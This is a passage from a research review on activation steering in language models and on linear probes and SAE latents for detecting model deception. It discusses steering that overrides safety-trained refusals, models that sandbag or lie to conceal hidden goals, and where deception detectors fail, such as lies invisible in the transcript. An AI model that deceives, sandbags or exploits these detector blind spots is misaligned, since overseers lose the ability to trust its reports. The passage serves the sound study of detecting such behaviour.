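If a concept's direction depends on the context, a researcher can choose among several steering vectors according to the input. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) does this with optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. If the activations with and without a concept form two bell-shaped clouds that differ only in position, the optimal way to move one onto the other is to shift every point by the difference in means. Ordinary steering applies this same shift to every input, so it is the right solution for a concept that affects all inputs alike.

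For other concepts, their method divides each set of activations into clusters and matches clusters without the concept to nearby clusters with it. The shift for an activation $h$ is then a weighted average of the differences between matched clusters:

$$v(h) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(h)\,(b_j - a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the centre of a cluster without the concept and $b_j$ is the centre of a cluster with it. The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger when the two clusters are well matched and $h$ is close to $a_i$.

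Suppose the clusters without the concept are centred at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and those with it at (0, 2) and (12, 0). The matching with the smallest total distance pairs (0, 0) with (0, 2) and (10, 0) with (12, 0), which gives two perpendicular shifts, (0, 2) and (2, 0). The overall difference in means is (1, 1). The cluster method moves an activation at (0, 0) almost exactly to (0, 2). Ordinary steering moves it to (1, 1), where no activations with the concept lie.

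When the activations are clustered, a shift chosen for each input should work better than a shared one. In tests of whether steering could override a behaviour learned in safety training, the cluster method succeeded more often than a single added vector in all seven models, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The tests used only about 100 inputs, so the smallest gain amounts to a single input. The single vector already succeeded 74 to 95% of the time, which left limited room for improvement.

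Abdullaev and colleagues tested their clustering method on refusal, toxicity and image style, not on a range of concepts with known granularity, so these gains are not strong evidence that clustering solves the problem of directions that change with the context. If their explanation is right, the method should help most with concepts such as numbers or the Golden Gate Bridge, and hardly at all with a professional tone.

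### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that steering individual inputs will remain unpredictable even with a well-aligned vector. They start from the input's own difference vector, its activation with a request for the concept minus its activation without one. This vector is the axis of the "cylinder". A steering vector $v$ at an angle $\theta$ to the axis has two parts:

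$$\lVert v \rVert \cos\theta \ \text{ along the axis}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert \sin\theta \ \text{ perpendicular to it}$$

Under this hypothesis, the part of the difference vector along the axis moves the output steadily towards the concept. The perpendicular part can make the concept appear sooner or later, depending on which way it points around the axis, because it also strengthens or weakens other concepts. Researchers can calculate how long the perpendicular part is, but they can't tell from the difference vector whether it will help.

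This happens because a model has more concepts than dimensions. If three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), a difference vector of (1, 1) could be an equal mixture of the first two or 1.41 times the third. The same sideways push could help in one case and do harm in the other.

Gao and colleagues tested three predictions on 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7b-Chat. First, they expected that shrinking the perpendicular part would delay the concept but keep answers coherent at higher strengths, and it did both. Second, they predicted that steerability would depend on the angle through a product of powers of $\sin\theta$ and $\cos\theta$. The correlation had a single clear peak as they varied the total power, as they expected. However, they chose the split between the two powers to fit the data, and many other smooth relationships could probably produce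 a similar peak.

The third prediction is that two inputs with similar difference vectors need not respond alike. The researchers compared the similarity of the difference vectors in pairs of inputs with the gap between the strengths at which the concept first appeared for each input. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

An ordinary linear direction plus noise could also explain the first and third results. In the example of 500 noisy vectors, each vector has a cosine of only 0.32 with the shared direction. If a researcher took one of them as the axis and removed everything perpendicular to it from the nearly perfect mean, the mean would lose about two thirds of its length and most of the concept, so the concept would appear later. Similarity between such vectors would also be a poor guide to how the inputs respond, because most of each vector would be noise.

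The hypothesis is compatible with the predictors that Braun and colleagues found, because those concern averages over a dataset, while the third prediction concerns single inputs. But Gao and colleagues expect directional agreement to predict steering better than separation does, because separation carries no information about the perpendicular part. Bhattarai and Alhanai's comparison doesn't support this, since their signal-to-noise ratio did at least as well as agreement in most models.

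## Why a concept can be easy to detect and hard to steer

A concept can be hard to steer even when its direction is the same in every context. A probe just has to read the concept from an activation, but a steering vector works only if the later layers respond to it.

In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues took their concept descriptions from the labels of particular SAE latents and tested those latents. They then tested the latent that best separated the labelled examples of each concept. This raised the average detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157 out of 2.

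### Two directions from the same activations

Suppose that activations with a concept have the mean $\mu_+$ and those without it have the mean $\mu_-$. Suppose also that both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies within a group and which numbers vary together. To detect the concept, a researcher needs a direction $w$ along which the two means are far apart compared with the spread within each group. The best direction maximises

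$$\frac{(w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-))^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto \mu_+ - \mu_-$, so

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The goal of steering is to turn a typical activation without the concept into a typical one with it. Adding the difference in means, $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, does this, and $v$ does not depend on $\Sigma$. If activations varied equally in every direction, $w$ and $v$ would point the same way, but activations in real models vary more in some directions than in others.

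For example, let the means be (0, 0) without the concept and (4, 1) with it. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The variances are then 4 and 0.25, so the reading direction is

$$w = (4/4,\ 1/0.25) = (1, 4)$$

while the steering direction is (4, 1). The concept changes the first number four times as much as the second, but the probe relies mostly on the second because it is less noisy. If both groups are bell-shaped, the reading direction has an AUROC of 0.98 and the steering direction 0.93.

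Adding (4, 1) to an activation at (0, 0) moves it exactly to the average for texts with the concept. Adding (1, 4), which is equally long, moves the first number only a quarter of the way and pushes the second six standard deviations past its average. The probe scores the resulting activation at 17, compared with 8 for an average text with the concept. A researcher who checked the steering only with the probe would conclude it had worked very well.

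A probe can give weight to a number that doesn't depend on the concept. If one number is the concept's strength plus the length of the text, and another is the length alone, a probe can recover the concept by subtracting the second from the first. Steering along the probe's direction would also change the model's record of the text's length.

### From the best probe to the difference in means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions between these two. They scaled each of the following directions to the same length:

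$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to reading, and as $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches the difference in means. The researchers expressed $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within a group.

The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, the measure was how far steering widened the gap between the model's scores for the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, it was how far steering shifted the next word from negative towards positive. A stronger push would make any direction look better, so all directions were compared at strengths that had the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

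Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference in means gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was best at larger $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The table shows the steering effect as a multiple of the effect of the difference in means.

| Concept | Model | $\lambda = \tau$ | $\lambda = 10\tau$ | $\lambda = 100\tau$ |
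|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

For sentiment, some intermediate directions steered much better than the difference in means. But the probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt used the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best probe and the best steering direction still differed in all six cases.

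The probe directions steer weakly because most of each push goes in directions other than the difference in means. Their cosine similarity with it was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as those along the difference in means, which was too little to compensate. These figures are for directions calculated from the formula, and a trained probe's direction may differ somewhat.

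Directions for reading a concept also transferred better between models than directions for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, using text unrelated to either concept. Probes transferred with this map kept 81 to 91% of their performance above chance, while the difference in means kept 44 to 93% of its steering effect. The map may account for some of the loss, because it fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than the unrelated text.

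### A detectable failure that steering can't correct

Sometimes neither direction helps. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. Liu called the wrong answers to these questions "overthinking" and trained a probe to distinguish them from other wrong answers. The probe was right 71.6% of the time, but none of 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors significantly improved the model's accuracy, although steering with the same code did change refusals.

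Liu argues that overthinking is hard to steer because its direction overlaps heavily with activity the model needs to answer the question. About 88% of the overthinking direction lay along a general direction from wrong to right answers. Adding that shared part to every activation lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points.

The result is weaker evidence of a gap between detection and steering than it may seem, since always guessing the more common class would have been right 66.7% of the time. The task also differs from steering towards a concept, because knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell you which other option is right. There may therefore be no single vector that would correct every wrong answer. A related probe for whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions. This is low but better than five standard measures of uncertainty, so the probe could help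 decide when the model should decline to answer.

### Whether the output already shows the concept

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test of whether a concept will steer that requires no steering. Researchers can take the output matrix, with which a model scores possible next tokens after the last layer, and apply it at an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens. The main measure in Billa's Linear Accessibility Profile is the share of prompts for which the correct word already has the highest score at layer $\ell$:

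$$A(\ell) = \text{share of prompts with } \arg\max_t \left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)_t = \text{correct word}$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it.

Billa tested this on 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" or "Asia". The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations for prompts with one answer and prompts with the other. In each of the five models Billa steered, the highest value of $A$ at any layer correlated across families with the largest rise in the target word's probability (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91). These are some of the families in Gemma 2 2B.

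| Answers | Highest $A$ (%) | Largest rise in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 41.1 | 19.8 |
| Metal / wood | 37.5 | 16.7 |
| Even / odd | 26.5 | 0.6 |
| Positive / negative | 13.1 | 1.9 |
| Round / flat | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dangerous / safe | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Concreteness doesn't explain this ranking, since "round" and "flat" refer to something anyone can see. A better explanation is that the output matrix treats sums almost linearly:

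$$W_U(h + v) \approx W_U h + W_U v$$

The vector's effect therefore depends on which tokens score highest in $W_U v$. For even and odd numbers, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd", so steering hardly worked even though $A$ was fairly high.

Many concepts are present in the middle layers in a form the output matrix can't decode. Given the start of a sequence such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", a small trained network could recover the next item from layer 1 of Gemma for most prompts, but the output matrix couldn't do so for even a tenth of them until layer 19. In another test, Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris". Steering at layer 13 didn't change the text, but when steered at layer 22, the model wrote that Big Ben was in "the heart of Paris, France".

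Billa describes such concepts as encoded nonlinearly, but a linear probe reached over 93% accuracy at every layer. For sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 at the best layer for steering. The probe's accuracy is less impressive if Billa trained it on the two groups used for steering, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so a probe that always output "no" would be right 98% of the time. For arithmetic, steering at the probe's best layer worked nearly as well as at the best layer for steering, raising the probability by 11.3 points compared with 13.0.

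The correlations overstate how well the profile ranks concepts that can be steered at all. If the output matrix never yields the right word, steering usually has no effect, and several such families are enough to produce a high correlation. Among families with $A$ above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.

Tasks with one-word answers also favour this measure, because it tests whether the output matrix can be used to pick out a particular word, and Billa counts steering as successful if that word becomes more probable. Deception has no one-word correct answer. When a model writes freely, later layers can also turn a vector that favours no particular word into a change of style or behaviour. Bas and Novak steered personality traits very effectively at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, where Billa's measure would probably have been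 close to zero for one-word answers.

Sometimes the same direction can be used to both detect and steer a concept. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a direction that distinguished languages and reliably changed the language of the output. The best layer varied with the model and the pair of languages. Removing the direction didn't remove all information about the language, so the direction was only part of how the models represented language.

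### Function vectors and concept vectors

The parts of a model that represent a concept most consistently may not be the ones that produce the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as antonym and cause, in four Llama and Qwen models. Each prompt gave several examples of a relation for the model to continue. The examples came in three formats: English questions and answers, the same in another language, and multiple choice.

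To find attention heads that help produce the right answer, the researchers scrambled the examples in a prompt so that they no longer shared a relation. They copied a head's average activation from intact prompts into the scrambled prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The summed output of the most effective heads is called a function vector. They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, even in different formats, and summed those outputs into a "concept vector". The top 20 heads from each method had at most four in common.

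Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from multiple-choice prompts and the other from open questions. The steering test used a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when a vector for "antonym" was added.

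| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French questions | start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Across the relations, function vectors usually steered best when the format matched, and concept vectors gave smaller but more consistent gains across formats. Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples of the relation, so they seem able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one.

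Part of this difference arises because the researchers chose the heads for function vectors by their effect on the answer. The small overlap between the lists is more informative, because it suggests that searching for the most general representation of a concept can lead to heads that have little influence on what the model writes. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads may detect the relation while others apply it, or may be a backup mechanism, but they tested neither idea.

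### AxBench and the methods that followed

Other methods in *AxBench* also ranked differently on detection and on steering. The table averages results from two layers in each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
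| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For detection, "prompting" means asking a language model whether the concept is present. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to produce example answers that contain it. The principal component was far worse than the probe at detection but slightly better at steering.

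In 2025, these results suggested that steering vectors were far inferior to prompts. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, closed the gap by training vectors to imitate what a prompt does. They ran the same answer through the model with and without an instruction to show the concept. The difference between the two sets of activations is the change caused by the instruction, and it was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Their method reproduces this pattern by replacing each activation $h$ with

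$$h + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

The method learns separate directions for reading and steering. It uses $w$ to determine from the activation how strongly to steer at each token, and $z$ is the vector it adds. The scores below are for layer 20, or for all layers where stated.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Fixed vector trained to imitate a prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |
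| Token-specific strength, same training | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |

In the larger model, one fixed vector added at a single layer scored almost three times as high as the difference in means. The difference in means therefore scored low in *AxBench* largely because it was a poor vector, not because adding a vector is a poor method. Varying the strength by token made no difference in the larger model when steering at a single layer. In the smaller model, the best method beat prompting partly by sacrificing the relevance of its answers.

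The method did less well on instructions about format. Gemma 2 9B followed 71.9% of them with the best version of the method and 85.7% with prompts. Some of these instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "multiple sections" can't specify that number.

Later work has also improved on other *AxBench* results. Jørgensen and Hansen brought SAEs close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model with a small number of extra weights, by using labelled data to select and label the latents. LoRA scored about 0.64 on Gemma 2 2B in the original benchmark, but *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for a version with a tuned training rate. The original rankings are therefore no longer a good guide to what each method can achieve.

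### Larger models and false answers

Some larger models recover from steering while they are writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards an unrelated SAE latent. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, compared with less than 1% for the smaller models. None of the models restarted without steering.

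A mistake in the text is often enough to make the model correct itself, even if it doesn't detect the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did in the same test. But after the correction, the model stayed on topic better than the text alone could explain. The researchers can't tell whether size, architecture or training caused the difference between models. They also excluded abstract latents, because it is harder to judge when an answer has drifted towards one, so it is unknown whether models resist those more or less.

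*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, tested steering models towards false answers. One question asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon), and the steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. Steering could make the smaller Gemma 3 models answer "owl", but the larger ones became incoherent first. The author later suggested that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make a fact harder to override. The test used only three questions, each with a vector from a single pair of words, so it can't show that better vectors would also fail.

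Larger models aren't generally harder to steer. Heyman and Vandeputte's scores were higher in the 9B model than in the 2B one, and Billa counted 9 of 23 word families as steerable in the largest Pythia model and 5 in the smallest. A more specific explanation is that it's hard to steer a model away from answers it gives consistently.

Sadeghi and Becker's results on factual questions support this. They steered models towards "unknown" and compared the effect on inconsistent wrong answers, which a model repeated in at most two of five further attempts, with the effect on consistent ones, which it repeated in at least four. Steering turned an additional 18 to 44% of the inconsistent answers into "I don't know", but only 2 to 5% of the consistent ones. Even random vectors changed the inconsistent answers more than the consistent ones. If larger models identify the caracara as a falcon more consistently,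 that alone could make them harder to steer towards "owl".

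## Deception: what detectors find and what they miss

To build a detector for a concept, researchers first have to decide which texts count as examples of it. This is easy for a concept like "mentions gold", but it is much of the difficulty for deception, because not every false statement is a lie and a true statement can still mislead.

### What a label for deception can capture

Suppose that a model is selling a used car and has read an inspection report.

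| What the model writes | False? | Believed false by the model? | Meant to mislead? | About lying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The brakes are fine", though the report says they are worn | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The brakes are fine", because the report wrongly says so | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The brakes passed last year", leaving out this year's failure | No | No | Yes | No |
| A story about a crooked car dealer, at the user's request | Only in the story | Only in the story | No | Yes |

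Checking the facts fills in only the first column. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) accepts any of three kinds of evidence for what a model believes: the context clearly states the truth, as the inspection report does; the model gives the true answer when nothing pushes it to lie; or the model could not have done well in training without learning the truth. Its detectors target only "knowing falsehoods", so they are not meant to catch the true but misleading remark about last year.

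Intent to deceive is harder to label. Researchers often label whether the prompt told the model to deceive instead, but a model can ignore that instruction or treat it as role-play.

### A probe trained on simple facts

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, used this substitute. They presented simple factual statements as the model's own words, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. They used only the beginning of each statement, such as "The blue whale is the", so the probe could not rely on whether the full statement was true. The probe therefore learned something closer to an intention or a role than to falsity.

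The probe nevertheless worked in much richer situations, such as a simulated trader concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test (sandbagging). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that the probe separated deceptive from honest responses in Llama 3.3 70B with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. But it also gave false alarms on scenarios that were merely about deception, and the lies in these tests were visible in the transcript or in the model's written reasoning.

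The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and found that it flagged a lot of harmless fiction. In another false alarm, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe classified the answer as deceptive.

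On a set of such role-based questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, the probe's AUROC was 0.374. This is worse than guessing, and reversing the probe's scores would have given 0.626. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds to a mismatch between the answer and the role, so that an honest spokesperson looks deceptive. They base this on reading individual examples, and did not test it by varying the role while keeping the answer the same. If they are right, the problem is that "deceptive" in the training prompts can refer to a character as well as to a statement.

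### Probes for particular types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote separate pairs of instructions for 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment, forgery and lying under pressure. In a sweep of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of factual statements and 2.7% for the layer. (These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and only three layers were in the sweep.)

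On ten test sets, the general probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each test set raised the mean to 0.797. The largest gain was on the MASK questions, where a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. In a game where the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, the general probe already scored 0.984, and using a specialised probe added almost nothing.

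The figure of 0.797 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same test set they used to calculate the figure. When they chose probes on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the chosen probe ranked first 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so its advantage is at least partly real. They also tested the probes on newly generated examples of each type. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types, but was among the three best for only 8.

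There are probably fewer than 16 distinct kinds of deception. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies gave nearly the same scores to the same texts, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Probes for overt lies, concealment and partial truths formed another group that was less closely correlated.

In nine of the ten test sets, linear probes trained on part of the set reached AUROCs of at least 0.993 on the rest, so a linear direction for deception was easy to find with the right examples. Some of these probes may have learned incidental features of the dataset, but the general probe was not limited by a lack of readable information.

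### Instructed and spontaneous lies

The lies that matter most in deployment are those nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares scenarios that tell Llama 3.1 70B to deceive with scenarios that only give it an incentive to. Both sets include fabrications (stating something false) and omissions (leaving out something important).

At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected for unrelated directions. They therefore overlap considerably but are still roughly 60 degrees apart. Part of the difference came from the setting, since the similarity rose when Luikham removed the direction that separates the two kinds of scenario.

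A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best result for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918, achieved by training at the end of the prompt and testing on the response. The gap was much wider for probes that also classified the type of deception. Those trained on spontaneous examples identified every instructed fabrication and 92% of instructed omissions. Those trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they classified 99.5% of honest answers correctly.

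Noisy labels could explain some of the asymmetry. Luikham labelled instructed responses by their instructions but used GPT-4.1 Mini to label the spontaneous ones. In a check of 120 responses, the model's ratings matched a person's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. Errors in the test labels lower a probe's score only when it is tested on spontaneous deception. They can't easily explain the whole gap, because a probe trained on spontaneous examples reached 0.981 against labels from GPT-4.1 Mini. Luikham also suggests that noise in the training labels may have helped the spontaneous probe by making it rely less on features specific to its setting, but did not test this by adding noise to the instructed labels.

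### Choosing which part of the activation to read

A probe may transfer badly because it has learned features that happen to accompany deception in its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such features in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on sandbagging and on two sets about insider trading. AUROC was 0.874 on one insider-trading set, 0.706 on the other, which consisted of reports, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

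The researchers then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and searched for a small subset that would transfer. At each step they added the direction that most improved the score on labelled examples from the test domain, but they still fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data. About 15 directions raised the AUROC to 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. The same number of highest-variance directions worked far worse on both.

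This search needs labelled examples of the deception the probe is meant to find, so it only shows what is possible. A more practical version used a language model to read the texts at the two extremes of each direction and rate how well the contrast would carry over to other domains. A probe restricted to the 19 directions with the top rating scored 0.881 on the reports, closing 78% of the gap, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The directions that transferred tended to have more abstract descriptions, while the original probe relied on surface features of the role-plays.

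One result suggests that the direction for deception changes with context. Yoo and Skapars kept the directions that a probe trained on sandbagging relied on most, then set their weights using the role-play data. The resulting probe did worse than guessing on sandbagging. This would happen if some of these directions point towards deception in one dataset and towards honesty in the other. That explanation is still a guess, because neither Yoo and Skapars nor Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the direction varies between individual examples, as Robertson and colleagues did with concept granularity.

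Other evidence suggests that different lies have a lot in common. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. When the activations were suitably converted, a probe also transferred between model families and between ways of eliciting the lie. This is compatible with Luikham's result, since two directions 60 degrees apart can overlap enough for a detector to work on blatant lies.

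### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

Denamganaï reports that on Liars' Bench, a benchmark with seven kinds of lie, every detector did worst where the transcript alone could not reveal the lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as lie detectors on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On kinds of lie missing from the training data, giving the detectors access to more layers did not always improve detection, but making them larger continued to help.

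Researchers often test such cases with "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. But a model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just have learned to produce the sentence. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If a detector doesn't flag such a statement as a lie, the label may be wrong rather than the detector.

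They therefore trained 13 new model organisms and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief. One organism, for example, believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. To check for this belief, they asked the organism for translations into languages that mark gender. On new tasks of this kind, the organisms built on their newer base model acted on the trained belief 78% of the time.

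Across 31 open models, detectors of prompted lies worked better in more capable models. This may partly explain why the probe trained on simple facts detected sandbagging so well in Llama 3.3 70B, but with an AUROC of only 0.518 in the much smaller Gemma 2 9B that Natarajan and colleagues used. However, the detectors did much worse on models trained to lie than on prompted lies in the same base models, as these medians show. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers.

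| Detector | Accuracy, prompted | Accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on simple facts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The probe trained on simple facts had close to chance accuracy, largely because its threshold was set on ordinary chat data and did not fit the test data. It still scored a random lie above a random honest answer about 75% of the time (AUROC 0.75).

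The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues repeated the gender test with the original model, using a prompt instead of training to produce the same behaviour. The probe trained on simple facts still did badly, so its failure came from the kind of lie rather than the training. The other probe reached 0.85, which suggests that it had failed before because training changed something it relied on.

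### Training on checkable falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these model organism types. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, nearly all written by models other than the one being probed. In every transcript, the context is enough to determine whether the model's last statement is false. Many transcripts consist of an answer, a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. They cover all four combinations of honest and deceptive answers and replies. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Their most elaborate probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange.

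They then tested the probes on falsehoods that the transcript cannot settle:

| Test | Evidence of the model's belief | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A hint makes the model change its answer to an exam question | The same answer in ten out of ten attempts without the hint | Close to 1 in Qwen models from 9 billion parameters up |
| Chinese models answer politically sensitive questions | Assumed from what the models learned in training | At least 0.98, except in the smallest model |
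| Eight model organisms deny a hidden goal | Trained into the model | 0.90 to 0.997 for five; 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others |

These tests leave out many unclear cases. For the political questions, the researchers used only answers that a judge considered clearly false or clearly truthful. For the hidden goals, they kept a lie only if another judge could identify it from the model's written reasoning, which the probe did not see. A lie that the model never spells out in its reasoning could be harder to detect.

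The probe also may have found only information that was available from the model's output scores. As a baseline, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the scores it gave to "No" and "Yes". The median AUROC for the hidden goals was 0.913 with this method and 0.908 with the probe. Someone who can read the model's output scores may therefore not need a probe for such cases.

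The lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly on maths questions and deny it. It rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of this behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example. Another model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe detected its denials of this goal to those customers with an AUROC of 0.997, but caught only 2% of its denials to users on the free tier. The model may "believe" the denial in that context, or the probe may have missed a real lie, and it isn't possible to tell which from the score alone.

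### SAE latents labelled "deception"

All these probes needed labelled examples of lies. SAEs don't need them, and many already have latents with labels such as "deception and manipulation". DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, checked whether such latents activate when a model lies to win a game. In the game, the model secretly leads one faction and will probably lose if it admits this when the other players ask. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

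In Gemma, latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 latents related to deception, but the model kept lying, even though the same procedure stopped it from mentioning bananas.

Rarity is a plausible cause, because an SAE's training text contains few of the model's own lies, so a latent labelled "deception" may respond to text about deception instead. The word's several meanings could also be responsible, since the model may represent a bluff in a game as closer to play than to fraud. To test whether rarity is the cause, researchers would have to train an SAE on many of a model's own lies and see whether a latent that responds to them appears. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't do this,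 and they describe their results as preliminary.

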